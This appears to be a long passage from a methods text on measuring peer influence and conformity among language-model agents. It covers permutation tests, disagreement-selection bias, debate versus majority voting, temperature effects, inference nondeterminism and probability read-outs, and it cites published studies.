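Suppose an agent answers A in nine of ten runs without a peer's message and in five of ten runs with one. Chance alone might produce this drop of 40 percentage points. A permutation test estimates how often a difference at least this large would appear if the message had no effect.

If the message makes no difference, all 20 answers come from the same distribution, and which ten the experimenter collected with the peer is irrelevant. The experimenter can therefore pool the answers, 14 A's and six others, and divide them into two groups of ten in every possible way. There are 184,756 such divisions. In 13,013 of them, the first group contains at least nine A's, and in another 13,013 it contains at most five. These are the divisions in which the groups differ by at least four A's, so the exact two-sided p-value is

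$$p = \frac{26{,}026}{184{,}756} \approx 0.14$$

A difference this large would arise about one time in seven without any peer influence. Ten runs per condition therefore cannot rule out chance on this question, though the message may still have had an effect. An experimenter who tests many questions separately also needs to correct for the number of tests, because some will give small p-values by chance.

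With more answers, checking every division becomes impractical. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) instead uses *B* random divisions and the count of those that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + *B*), where the added ones account for the original division. This requires no further model calls, which are usually the main cost.

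Their version also works for free text, where answers rarely match word for word. They measure how similar in meaning the original prompt's answers are to one another and to the changed prompt's answers. They then check whether the two sets of similarities differ more than they do after reshuffling. In one test, telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian detectably changed its answers to a health question, but telling it to act as a doctor did not.

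### Pooling the test over many questions

Small shifts on many questions can together be convincing evidence of an effect, even if no single shift is. Yang and colleagues tested for a pooled effect by editing descriptions of 100 medical cases, for example by swapping the patient's gender. They collected ten yes-or-no answers to each version from two Llama models, measured how far the two sets of answers differed in each case, and averaged over the cases. They then shuffled the answers between versions 10,000 times within each case, so that differences between patients could not be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

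Their measure of difference can't be negative, so, like the influence score, it is above zero even when there is only noise. The test corrects for this by comparing the observed average with the averages from the shuffled answers, which contain the same noise. This correction can change the conclusion. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient could manage at home, the 8B and 70B models had almost the same average difference (0.0201 and 0.0192). But the 70B model's answers varied less from run to run, and its shuffled average was less than half the 8B model's, so the difference was statistically significant only for the 70B model.

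The same procedure would correct the noise bias in Laustsen and colleagues' influence scores if the solo answers came from a matched re-ask, in which the agent sees its earlier answer and is asked to reconsider, but sees no peer answers. They used fresh first answers instead, so a small p-value could result from the request to reconsider or from the agent's earlier answer rather than from peer influence.

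Yang and colleagues found differences larger than sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Only two of those 14 also showed a significantly larger effect than a harmless paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. The two tests used different statistics, so the choice of control may not account for the whole drop from 14 to two. A permutation test can show that two prompts produce different answers without showing which part of the prompt caused the difference.

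## Why chance changes look like conformity to the majority

An agent that gives a minority answer and then switches to the majority's answer seems to have conformed. When the agents are copies of one model, chance produces the same pattern, because the majority's answer is usually the one the agent gives most often alone. The pattern is stronger in studies limited to questions on which the agents disagree.

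### How disagreement selects unstable answers

Copies of one model share an answer distribution, so they can disagree only on questions where that model's answers vary. If the model has two possible answers and gives its modal answer with probability *p*, five copies disagree with probability

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

This is 83% when *p* is 0.7, and 10% when *p* is 0.98.

If a benchmark has 1,000 questions, a model might give its most common answer with probability 0.98 on 900 of them and 0.7 on the other 100. Five copies of the model will then disagree on about 86 of the 900 questions and 83 of the 100. Those 100 questions are a tenth of the benchmark but produce almost half of the disagreements.

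Selecting questions where copies disagree also selects for unusual answers to those questions. On each of the 86 steady questions, at least one copy happened to give an answer that it gives only 2% of the time, and it would almost certainly answer differently if run again. A resample differs from the first answer 4% of the time across all steady questions, but 22% of the time on those that produced a disagreement. Across all the disagreement questions in this example, 33% of resamples would differ from the first answer, compared with 8% across the whole benchmark.

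The no-peer condition therefore has to start from the same questions and the same first answers as the peer condition. If an experimenter instead compared two new solo calls on each disagreement question, the baseline would be only 23%, because the new first answers would include fewer flukes.

Of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions that Hao and colleagues used, 1,048 passed this selection for GPT-4o, 141 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 67 for Llama-3-8B. They left Llama out of the rest of the study because it had too few disagreements to analyse.

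Llama ran at temperature zero, which suppresses most sampling variation, so its low count doesn't show that it knew the answers. When Pinhanez and colleagues tested the same model on another benchmark at temperature 1.0, its answers often varied from run to run.

The questions that remain after this selection are also harder. GPT-4o's first answers were right 36.9% of the time on questions where its copies disagreed and about 85% of the time on the others. Its conformity rate covers only the fifth of the benchmark where its copies disagreed, and DeepSeek's covers only 3%. Neither rate measures how easily peers would change an answer on a typical question, where the copies agree from the start.

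### Returning to the modal answer

Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and one of five copies has answered B. Most of the others will probably have answered A. If the copies are run again without seeing each other's answers, one that answered B will switch to A 70% of the time, which looks like joining the majority. One that answered A will switch to B only 30% of the time. Copies in the minority therefore appear more than twice as easy to influence.

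Over all questions, these changes cancel out. The 30% of agents that start with B switch to A 70% of the time, and the 70% that start with A switch to B 30% of the time, so 21% of all agents switch in each direction. Chance alone does not make the agents agree more on average.

That balance disappears if the study keeps only the questions on which the copies disagreed, because then no group starts out unanimous. If the five copies in each group answered again independently, 17% of groups would be unanimous on questions where the modal answer has probability 0.7, and 90% where it has probability 0.98. In the 1,000-question example, more than half of the disagreeing groups would appear to reach consensus even though the copies exchanged no messages.

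Chance can even produce what looks like a response to the size of the majority. Suppose the model's probability of answering A rather than B varies between questions, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An agent answers B, and *j* of its four peers answer A. All five answers are samples from the same distribution, so the peers' answers help predict the agent's next answer. The probability that a fresh resample gives A is (*j* + 1)/7, which increases with *j*.

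| Peers who gave the other answer | Chance that the agent switches when it runs again alone |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 14% |
| 1 of 4 | 29% |
| 2 of 4 | 43% |
| 3 of 4 | 57% |
| 4 of 4 | 71% |

No agent in the example has read another agent's answer, yet the result looks like a conformity curve. A flip rate that rises with the number of opposing peers is therefore weak evidence of influence when the peers are copies of the same model that each gave their own answer.

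An experiment gives much better evidence of peer influence when the experimenter decides what the peers say. Hao and colleagues took 250 questions on which a GPT-4o agent had given a wrong answer and kept it when it reconsidered alone. They wrote the answers of four peers and ran each agent with zero, one, two and three of those peers correct. The agents' final accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The same agents, with the same first answers, took part in all four versions, so selection cannot explain the increase. GPT-4o does follow its peers, at least on questions like these.

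Comparing two peer conditions on the same agents also avoids the problem. In the main experiment, 98 agents kept a correct answer when alone and had no peer who shared it. Of these, 68.4% adopted a peer's wrong answer after reading only the peers' answers, and 95.9% did after also reading the reasoning. Some of the 68.4% may have switched by chance, but the 27.5-point increase is hard to attribute to anything but the reasoning.

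Agents return to the most common answer less often when they are re-asked than when they are resampled, because an agent that sees its earlier answer tends to keep it. In Huang and Zhang's replays, models that saw a bare verdict switched away from it 0.53 times as often as a fresh draw would. If that factor applied to the example above, 37% of the agents that drew B would switch to A, and 16% of those that drew A would switch away from it. Agents in the minority would still switch more than twice as often as those in the majority.

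A matched no-peer condition removes this effect from the estimate, because agents return to the modal answer there too. If 37% of minority agents switch to A without peers and 80% switch after reading their peers' responses, the peers account for 43 percentage points. The correct baseline is the no-peer rate for minority agents. The rate for all agents is about 22% in this example, and subtracting that would attribute 58 points to the peers.

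### What a vote gains without any communication

The return to the modal answer also explains why repeated sampling can improve accuracy. Self-consistency means sampling one model several times and taking the most frequent answer. A single run may give an unusual answer, but that answer is seldom the most frequent across all the runs.

Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.7 and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. A majority vote is then right 78% of the time with three runs, 84% with five, and about 97% with 21. If the right answer instead has probability 0.3, voting lowers accuracy, and a vote among five runs is right only 16% of the time. Voting makes the group choose the most probable answer more often than a single run does, which improves a benchmark score as long as that answer is right often enough.

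With more than two options, the right answer can win even if the model gives it less than half the time. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a lower bound for this case. If there are *K* possible answers and the right one is more probable than its nearest rival by a margin Δ, then a vote among *N* independent agents is right with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K} \,-\, 1\right)^2}$$

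provided that *N* is greater than *K*/Δ². The bound approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, however small the margin. It reveals little about small groups, though. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and three wrong ones have 0.2 each, the bound applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. They give a second bound for a right answer with probability *p* above one half, $1 - \exp(-2N(p - 1/2)^2)$, which covers groups of any size. For five agents and *p* = 0.7 it guarantees only 33%, far below the actual 84%.

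In a debate among several agents, a majority vote on the first answers could produce this gain before any agent reads a message. A study that compares a debate with a single agent may therefore attribute the improvement to the exchange of arguments when it came from the vote.

### Debate or vote

Choi and colleagues separated the two by comparing the vote on the agents' first answers with the vote after debate. They ran five copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks, including simple arithmetic, school maths problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven benchmarks.

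| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate in which all agents read one another, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate in which agents read only some peers, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The vote on first answers beat every form of debate on average, and longer debates generally did worse than short ones. Qwen's lead for the vote came from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time against 76% after two rounds of full debate, and from GSM8K, where it scored 94.0% against 88.7%. On the other five benchmarks together, the same debate was slightly ahead, at 70.3% to 69.1%. Llama's vote kept a small lead on those five, at 66.1% to 64.7%. Each benchmark had between 100 and 300 questions, so gaps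 of a point or two may be chance.

Choi and colleagues found much the same with three copies of GPT-4 on four benchmarks, where the debates' accuracy was always within two points of the vote's. When they gave Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat the vote on medical questions by up to 1.8 points. With another set of roles on GSM8K, the vote was right 93.7% of the time and the best debate 89.0%.

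The method used to extract an answer from the agent's text can reverse the ranking of debate and voting. Choi and colleagues told each agent to end with its answer in a fixed format. When they instead used the extraction method of an earlier debate study on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. Some of the reported benefits of debate may therefore come from answers that were right the first time but that the software failed to extract.

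### Why counting peers' answers leaves the average agent where it was

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model of debate in which each agent has a weight for each possible answer. It gives an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.7. On average, 3.5 of their five first answers will be right. Adding the five answers to the weights puts an average of 10.5 out of 15 on the right answer, so the average belief stays at 0.7. In any particular debate, though, the belief will move. If all five answers are right, it rises to 12/15, or 0.8, and if only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 0.6.

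In general, let an agent's belief in the right answer be *p* and its total weight *S*, and suppose it reads *n* answers whose authors' beliefs also average *p*. Its expected belief after the round is

$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p$$

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The quantity changes from one step to the next, but its expected next value equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

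The vote, however, becomes slightly less accurate after an exchange in this model, because the agents become more likely to be wrong together while staying just as accurate individually. In the example, a vote on the five first answers is right 83.7% of the time. After one exchange, the agents all have the same belief, which depends on the luck of one set of first answers, and a new vote is right 82.6% of the time.

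The conclusion depends heavily on how agents update. In the model, a peer's answer adds the same weight whether it is right or wrong and however well the peer argues for it. The model therefore leaves out what people who favour debate expect, which is that sound arguments persuade more often than flawed ones. The theorem shows that debate does not help the average agent if agents merely count answers, but whether real language models do this is an empirical question.

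The theorem also requires each agent to have the same average belief as the agents it reads. This condition holds for identical agents that all read one another. Choi and colleagues show that it can fail when agents form a ring and read only their neighbours, because neighbours may then see different answers and form different beliefs.

As a test, they tracked the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds and described the lines as essentially flat. For Qwen, that is accurate for several benchmarks, such as the common-sense questions, where accuracy went from 82.3% to 83.4%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series may also start too late. On arithmetic, Qwen's accuracy is 54.0% in the first round listed, while single Qwen agents averaged 81.4%, so that round probably came after the first exchange. If so, the flat line for arithmetic begins after a drop of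 27 points.

A more direct test froze a debate on formal logic after each round and ran the next round five times. In all six comparisons, the average accuracy of the reruns was within 2.3 points of the previous round's. This supports the model, though only for one benchmark and two small language models. Average accuracy could also stay flat without any counting, for example if agents ignored their peers.

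Choi and colleagues then changed the rules of debate. Under one rule, an agent keeps any answer that matches the previous round's majority. Under another, it copies the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both rules enforce conformity, and both raised Qwen's average after two rounds to about 76%, just short of the 76.9% from the plain vote. The majority's answer was usually the best guess, so copying it helped preserve the accuracy gained by voting.

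In a third version, any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average rose to 82.9% after five rounds. Choi and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what debate could gain if correct answers persisted, but some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with debate, because keeping every right answer would raise an agent's score even if it never read a peer's message. For example, an agent that gives the right answer 40% of the time has a 92% chance of giving it at least once in five independent attempts.

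### Changed answers and an unchanged vote

Unlike *Debate or Vote*, the GPT-4o experiment includes a comparison vote taken after agents have reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues sent only the questions on which agents disagreed to a second round and kept the first vote on the rest.

| Group decision on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no vote | 75.13% | 700 |
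| Vote on first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after reconsidering alone | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after reading peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after reading peers' answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

The first vote was only about one point more accurate than a single agent, because the five copies already agreed on almost four fifths of the questions. Reconsidering alone added another 1.1 points, as 130 questions went from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong. Part of that gain may come from voting again where the first vote was close. When the right answer has probability 0.7, taking a fresh vote whenever the first five answers disagree raises accuracy from 84% to 86%, but it lowers accuracy by the same amount when a wrong answer has probability 0.7.

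Full debate was exactly as accurate as reconsidering alone and used 57% more tokens. Each method's final vote was right on 107 questions that the other's got wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.59 to +0.59 percentage points, so debate could still slightly help or hurt accuracy. Some of these 214 differences would probably also appear between two rounds of solo reconsideration, since chance can change the result of a close vote.

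On the disagreement questions, individual agents' answers were more accurate after full debate (45.9% right) than after solo reconsideration (42.2%). Individual accuracy can rise without changing the group's vote. If three of five agents are right and the other two switch to their answer, individual accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the group's answer was already right.

Among the agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, 49.2% had no peers with the right answer, and only 11.3% had a majority with it. Peers can therefore change many answers, and even raise the agents' average accuracy, without improving the group's decision.

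Batra and colleagues found a slightly more favourable result for debate in groups of three. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the vote on first answers by 1.2 points for both Qwen3.5-9B (from 88.0% to 89.2%) and Gemma-4-E4B, and by 0.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence interval includes zero. These figures cover only questions on which the software could read every agent's answer. Unreadable answers were most common in the first round, so counting them as wrong would have raised the apparent gain to about three points.

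Debate had a larger effect on how often the groups were unanimously wrong. In all three models, the three agents gave the same wrong answer on more questions after debate than after the same number of rounds of reflection. The difference was 3.1 percentage points, calculated before rounding, for Qwen (9.8% against 6.6%), 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama (19.2% against 11.8%). When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups that debated ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time. Without communication, Qwen groups did so 54% of the time and Llama groups 43%.

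Batra and colleagues also looked at groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended the debate unanimous. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of them settled on the initial majority's answer. Chance could produce similar figures without any deference to the majority. If three agents split two to one on a question with two possible answers, then answer again independently and all happen to agree, they will settle on the first majority's answer 67% of the time when the more likely answer has probability 0.7, and 90% when it has probability 0.9. The stronger evidence of peer influence is that debating groups with such a split became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as groups that only reflected.

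Agents that copy one another tend to be right or wrong together, which weakens a vote. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective independent voters. If ρ is the correlation between two agents' being right, then three agents count as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

voters. This equals 3 when the agents' errors are independent and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the first answers had differed, groups that debated for twelve rounds had between 1.02 and 1.07 effective voters, depending on the model, while groups that only reflected had between 1.70 and 2.10. Each debating agent may have learned from the other two, so its answer can still be as good as the first vote. But once one agent's answer is known, the agreement of the other two adds almost no further evidence that it is right.

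## Temperature, temperature zero and ways to remove sampling noise

Setting the temperature to zero removes less variation than one might expect, and it can also change what the experiment measures. Many experimenters use it to avoid mistaking chance changes for conformity, and they assume that any remaining change must come from the prompt. An experimenter can remove more of the noise by reading the model's answer probabilities instead of sampling answers, or by using the same random numbers with and without the peer's message.

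### What temperature does to an answer

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which *T* is the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by a small *T* widens the gaps between them, so probability shifts from the other tokens to the most likely one. As *T* approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The software can't divide by zero, so at a temperature of zero it always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

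Suppose an agent answers with a single letter, and at temperature 1.0 it gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A is then 1.5 times as likely as B. At temperature *T* this ratio becomes $1.5^{1/T}$. At temperature 0.5 it is therefore 1.5² = 2.25, and the probability of A is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The table compares this agent with one that gives A with probability 0.9 at temperature 1.0.

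| Temperature | Near-tie: chance of A | Two runs differ | Clear favourite: chance of A | Two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60% | 48% | 90% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% | 98.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 21% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Halving the temperature almost eliminates disagreement when one answer is much more likely than the others, but hardly reduces it when two answers are nearly tied. Debate experiments select questions on which copies of a model disagree, so many of their questions are near-ties. A moderately lower temperature will therefore reduce disagreement less in these experiments than on an ordinary benchmark.

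For an agent that reasons before it answers, the formula applies to each token of the reasoning, not to the answer as a whole. Greedy decoding can therefore produce an answer that the agent rarely gives when it samples. Suppose an agent can start a physics problem in three ways. At temperature 1.0, it picks one method with probability 0.4, and that method always leads to B. It picks each of the other two with probability 0.3, and both always lead to A. So the agent answers A with probability 0.6, but at temperature zero it always starts with the most likely method and answers B. It looks steady, even though a peer who argues for A is arguing for the answer it would usually give at temperature 1.0.

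### The same push at two temperatures

Temperature can affect how often an agent changes its answer on its own and how much a peer's message influences that answer. Even if the message shifts the model's scores by the same amount at every temperature, its effect on the probability of an answer, in percentage points, will differ.

Suppose a peer's message doubles the odds of B against A at temperature 1.0. An agent that gives B 40% of the time without the message gives it 57% of the time with the message, an increase of 17 points. At temperature 0.5, the same shift in scores raises B from 31% to 64%, an increase of 33 points. At temperature zero, the agent switches from never giving B to always giving it.

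The pattern reverses for an agent that gave B only 10% of the time. The message raises the rate of B by about 8 points at temperature 1.0 and by 3.5 points at 0.5. At zero it has no effect, because A still has the higher score. Lowering the temperature therefore exaggerates a peer's effect on some questions and hides it on others. Which outweighs the other depends on the study's questions, so the experimenter has to measure it.

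### What happened when researchers varied the temperature

The most relevant test varied the temperature of GPT-4o agents on GPQA-Diamond. Hao and colleagues report the flip rate when agents reconsidered alone and the strict-conformity rate, which covers only agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone. The last column converts the strict-conformity rate into a share of all agent-question pairs.

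| Temperature | Flip rate alone | Strict conformity | Strict conformity, share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2% | 29.2% | 17.7% |
| 0.5 | 45.8% | 25.9% | 14.1% |
| 1.0 | 47.3% | 27.0% | 14.2% |

The solo baseline rose by 8 points between temperatures 0 and 1.0. With about 525 pairs at each temperature, the standard error of that difference would be a little over 3 points, so the rise is probably real. But the baseline was 39% at temperature zero, so switching from 1.0 to 0 would have removed only about a sixth of the solo flips.

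Strict conformity shows no clear trend with temperature. At temperature zero its 95% confidence interval runs from 24.2% to 34.4%, which includes the other two estimates. The peers' effect may still have changed, because strict conformity includes flips that happen by chance. If a higher temperature added chance flips while the total stayed level, the peers' own contribution must have shrunk. The flip rate with peers would help settle whether it did, but it is published only for temperature zero, where it exceeds the solo rate by 7.2 points.

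The three rows may also cover different questions. If the copies answered the first round again at each temperature, they probably disagreed on a different set of questions each time.

Laustsen and colleagues varied the peer's temperature instead. On the sarcasm task, they had Qwen2.5 72B write its labels and explanations at temperature 0.2, at its default and at 1.2. They showed this output to Llama 3.3 70B. The influence score was 0.52 at the low setting and 0.53 at the other two. With the roles reversed, it was 0.13, 0.13 and 0.12. The backfiring scores changed by at most 0.02.

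These results suggest that how the peer's text was sampled made little difference to its persuasiveness, at least for one pair of models on one task. They do not show how the receiving agent's temperature affects its susceptibility, because that temperature was held constant. The peer's label was also fixed, because every message had to oppose the agent's answer, so the peer's temperature could mainly change the wording of a short explanation.

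### A curve that temperature should have flattened

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did vary the temperature of the agents that receive the peers' opinions. Each agent sees a list of all the other agents with the opinion each supports, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels", and replies with the opinion it wants to support. It does not see its own earlier opinion and writes no reasoning. If *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows

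$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}$$

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and *h* measures its own bias towards one of the opinions. The curves measured at temperatures 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 overlapped closely for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B on three pairs of opinions, and β and *h* varied by less than the uncertainty in their estimates.

This is surprising when the same formula, rewritten as $1/(1 + e^{-2\beta(m+h)})$, is compared with the softmax formula. For a single draw between two opinions whose scores differ by Δ, softmax gives $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/T})$. If every prompt with the same *m* produced the same score gap, all the randomness would come from that draw, and β would be proportional to 1/*T*. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 should then have cut β to a fifth of its value and visibly flattened the curve.

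The likely explanation is that prompts with the same *m* were not identical. For every query, the researchers gave the agents new random two-character names and shuffled the list. If these details move the scores by much more than the temperature does, the curve mostly reflects how many versions of the list favour each opinion. Temperature would then hardly matter, and setting it to zero would leave most of the variation.

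The test only covers temperatures up to 0.5, below the common default of 1.0, and has no condition without peers. It therefore supports the claim that low temperatures make little difference to how these two models follow a majority, but it does not show how temperature affects their solo baseline.

Temperature also made little difference in a study of longer chains of influence. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose among 48 unfamiliar songs and recommend the ones they liked, with or without seeing how many recommendations each song already had. Seeing the counts shifted the recommendations away from those that agents made independently. The researchers measured this shift as a divergence, which is zero when the two sets of recommendations have the same distribution. When they listed the songs in order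 of popularity and lowered the temperature of the non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, the overall divergence did not fall.

The outcomes also did not become more predictable from one parallel run to the next, perhaps partly because chance entered these runs in other ways. Every song started with no recommendations, the software broke ties in the list at random, and each agent had a randomly assembled persona with its own musical tastes. Small early differences can grow at any temperature, because each agent's recommendations change the counts that the next agent sees.

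A study should use the same temperature in both conditions. If the results are meant to describe a working system, it should also be the temperature that system runs at, because an agent may favour different answers at temperature zero than at 1.0.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers at temperature zero

In principle, greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Hao and colleagues ran five copies of GPT-4o at temperature zero with identical first-round prompts, yet the copies often disagreed. Copies of the other models, which seem to have used the same setting, disagreed less often.

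| Model | MMLU-Pro questions with disagreement (of 4,900) | GPQA-Diamond questions with disagreement (of 198) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,048 (21%) | 105 (53%) |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 (7%) | 87 (44%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 (3%) | 60 (30%) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67 (1.4%) | 3 (1.5%) |

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4 and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real models use more digits, but they also add up far more numbers, so the order can still change the result.

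The order of the additions can change from call to call because a provider's servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the fastest way to split up the arithmetic depends on batch size. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how many other requests arrive at the same moment, which the experimenter can't see or control.

These differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But if two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning can then diverge. A long chain of reasoning has many such near-ties, and a hard question probably has more that affect the answer. That would fit the higher rates of disagreement on GPQA-Diamond.

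In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen3 model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

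The remedy slows the model down, and experimenters can apply it only to a model they run themselves. With a model hosted by a provider, they have to treat temperature zero as another setting with an unknown amount of noise and measure the solo baseline as usual. They should also interleave the calls for the two conditions. If all the solo calls ran at night and all the peer calls during the day, a difference in server load could affect one condition more than the other. Hao and colleagues interleaved their calls when they varied the number of correct peers, so any change in the service would have been spread over all four versions.

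Even full determinism would not give a solo flip rate of zero, because a re-ask changes the prompt. Hu and Qu did not sample, yet they still found harmful revisions after a plain re-ask. Under determinism, rerunning the same prompt also adds no information, so the experimenter has to vary the questions or the wording to learn how stable the agent is.

### Reading probabilities instead of drawing answers

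An experimenter who can see the model's token probabilities doesn't need to sample answers. Hu and Qu take the probabilities of the option letters at the point where the answer should come and rescale them to add up to one. For example, if the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.54, 0.27, 0.06 and 0.03, with 0.10 spread over the rest of its vocabulary, the rescaled probability of A is 0.54/0.90, or 0.6. An estimate of this probability from 100 sampled answers would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

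Reading probabilities also shows how far an answer moved, not just whether the top option changed. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the plain re-ask lowered the average probability of the model's most probable wrong option by 0.015, even though it changed a tenth of the correct answers to wrong ones. The average could hide large movements in opposite directions, and some of the flips may have been near-ties, where a small movement was enough to change the top option.

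Dhayalkar applied the same idea to degrees of belief. The model states how likely a claim is to be true as a two-digit number, and instead of drawing the digits, the researcher calculates the average number the model would write:

$$x = \frac{1}{99}\sum_{n=0}^{99} n\,P(n)$$

Here $P(n)$ is the probability that the model writes the number *n*, which equals the probability of the first digit times the probability of the second digit given the first. Dividing by 99 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, and Dhayalkar calls this value the agent's credence. If the model would write 75 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, its credence is (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 40)/99, or about 0.69. The calculation takes one batched pass through the model for the ten possible first digits and requires no random draw.

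Repeated readings differ by at most 0.005, an order of magnitude less than any effect that Dhayalkar reports. With so little noise, a single exchange is enough to show whether a peer's message moved the agent in that context. Dhayalkar measures the movement with a weight:

$$\lambda = \frac{x' - x}{x_{\text{peer}} - x}$$

where $x'$ is the agent's credence after the message. A weight of 1 means that the agent fully adopted the peer's position, 0 means that it did not move, and a negative weight means that it moved away from the peer.

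Even with a precise read-out, the study still needs its no-peer control, because the weight also includes any effect of being asked again. Suppose an agent starts at 0.40, reads a peer at 0.80 and ends at 0.60. The weight is 0.5, so the agent seems to have moved halfway to its peer. If the same agent moves to 0.50 when it reconsiders alone, only half of the movement depended on the peer's message.

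A credence also differs from an answer distribution. An agent with a credence of 0.69 might say "true" every time it is asked for a verdict, because 0.69 is above one half. Even a large, precisely measured shift in credence, such as from 0.69 to 0.55, might therefore leave the agent's answers unchanged.

### Where probability read-outs fall short

The method requires access to the probabilities, which some hosted services do not provide and others provide for only a few tokens. When Hao and colleagues recorded GPT-4o's confidence, they requested the probability of only the most likely token at each position. This gave them the probability of the letter the model wrote, but not how the remaining probability was divided among the other options.

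A more serious limit is that most read-outs skip the written reasoning. Hu and Qu's models and Dhayalkar's had to answer immediately. An agent that reasons for several hundred tokens may reach different answers and respond to its peers differently, so we may learn little about the agent people will use from a precise measurement of the immediate answer.

Reading the probability after the reasoning does not solve the problem, because by then the reasoning has largely determined the answer. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, the probability of GPT-4o's first answer letter averaged 84.5% for agents that later changed their answer when alone and 88.6% for agents that kept their answer in all three second-round conditions. The standard deviation within each group was around 20 points, so the probability barely separates agents that will change their answer from those that will not.

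The experimenter could sample several chains of reasoning, read the answer probabilities at the end of each and average them. This gives an unbiased estimate of the answer distribution, but it removes only the noise from sampling the final letter. Suppose half of an agent's chains lead to A with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05. The variance of a single sampled answer, scored 1 for A and 0 for B, is 0.25. The variance of a single read-out is 0.45², or about 0.20. Reading probabilities therefore saves only about a fifth of the runs here, because most of the noise comes from which chain is sampled.

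Near-ties also remain a problem if the experimenter records only the most likely answer. An agent at 51% for A and 49% for B may switch to B when a comma moves. Reporting the change in probability avoids counting a small shift as a complete reversal, but the shift may still come from the rewording rather than the peer. Running several wordings of both prompts would show how much the probabilities move when only the wording changes.

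### Using the same random numbers twice

When an experimenter has to sample, they can at least make the same draws in both conditions. The Gumbel-max method makes this possible. Instead of calculating the softmax probabilities and drawing from them, the software adds a random number $g_i$ to each token's scaled score and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

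Each $u_i$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The chance that a token wins is exactly its softmax probability, so the method does not change the agent's behavior in either condition. The experimenter can couple the two runs by saving the random numbers from the run without the peer's message and reusing them in the run with it. If the message does not change the scores, the same token wins again.

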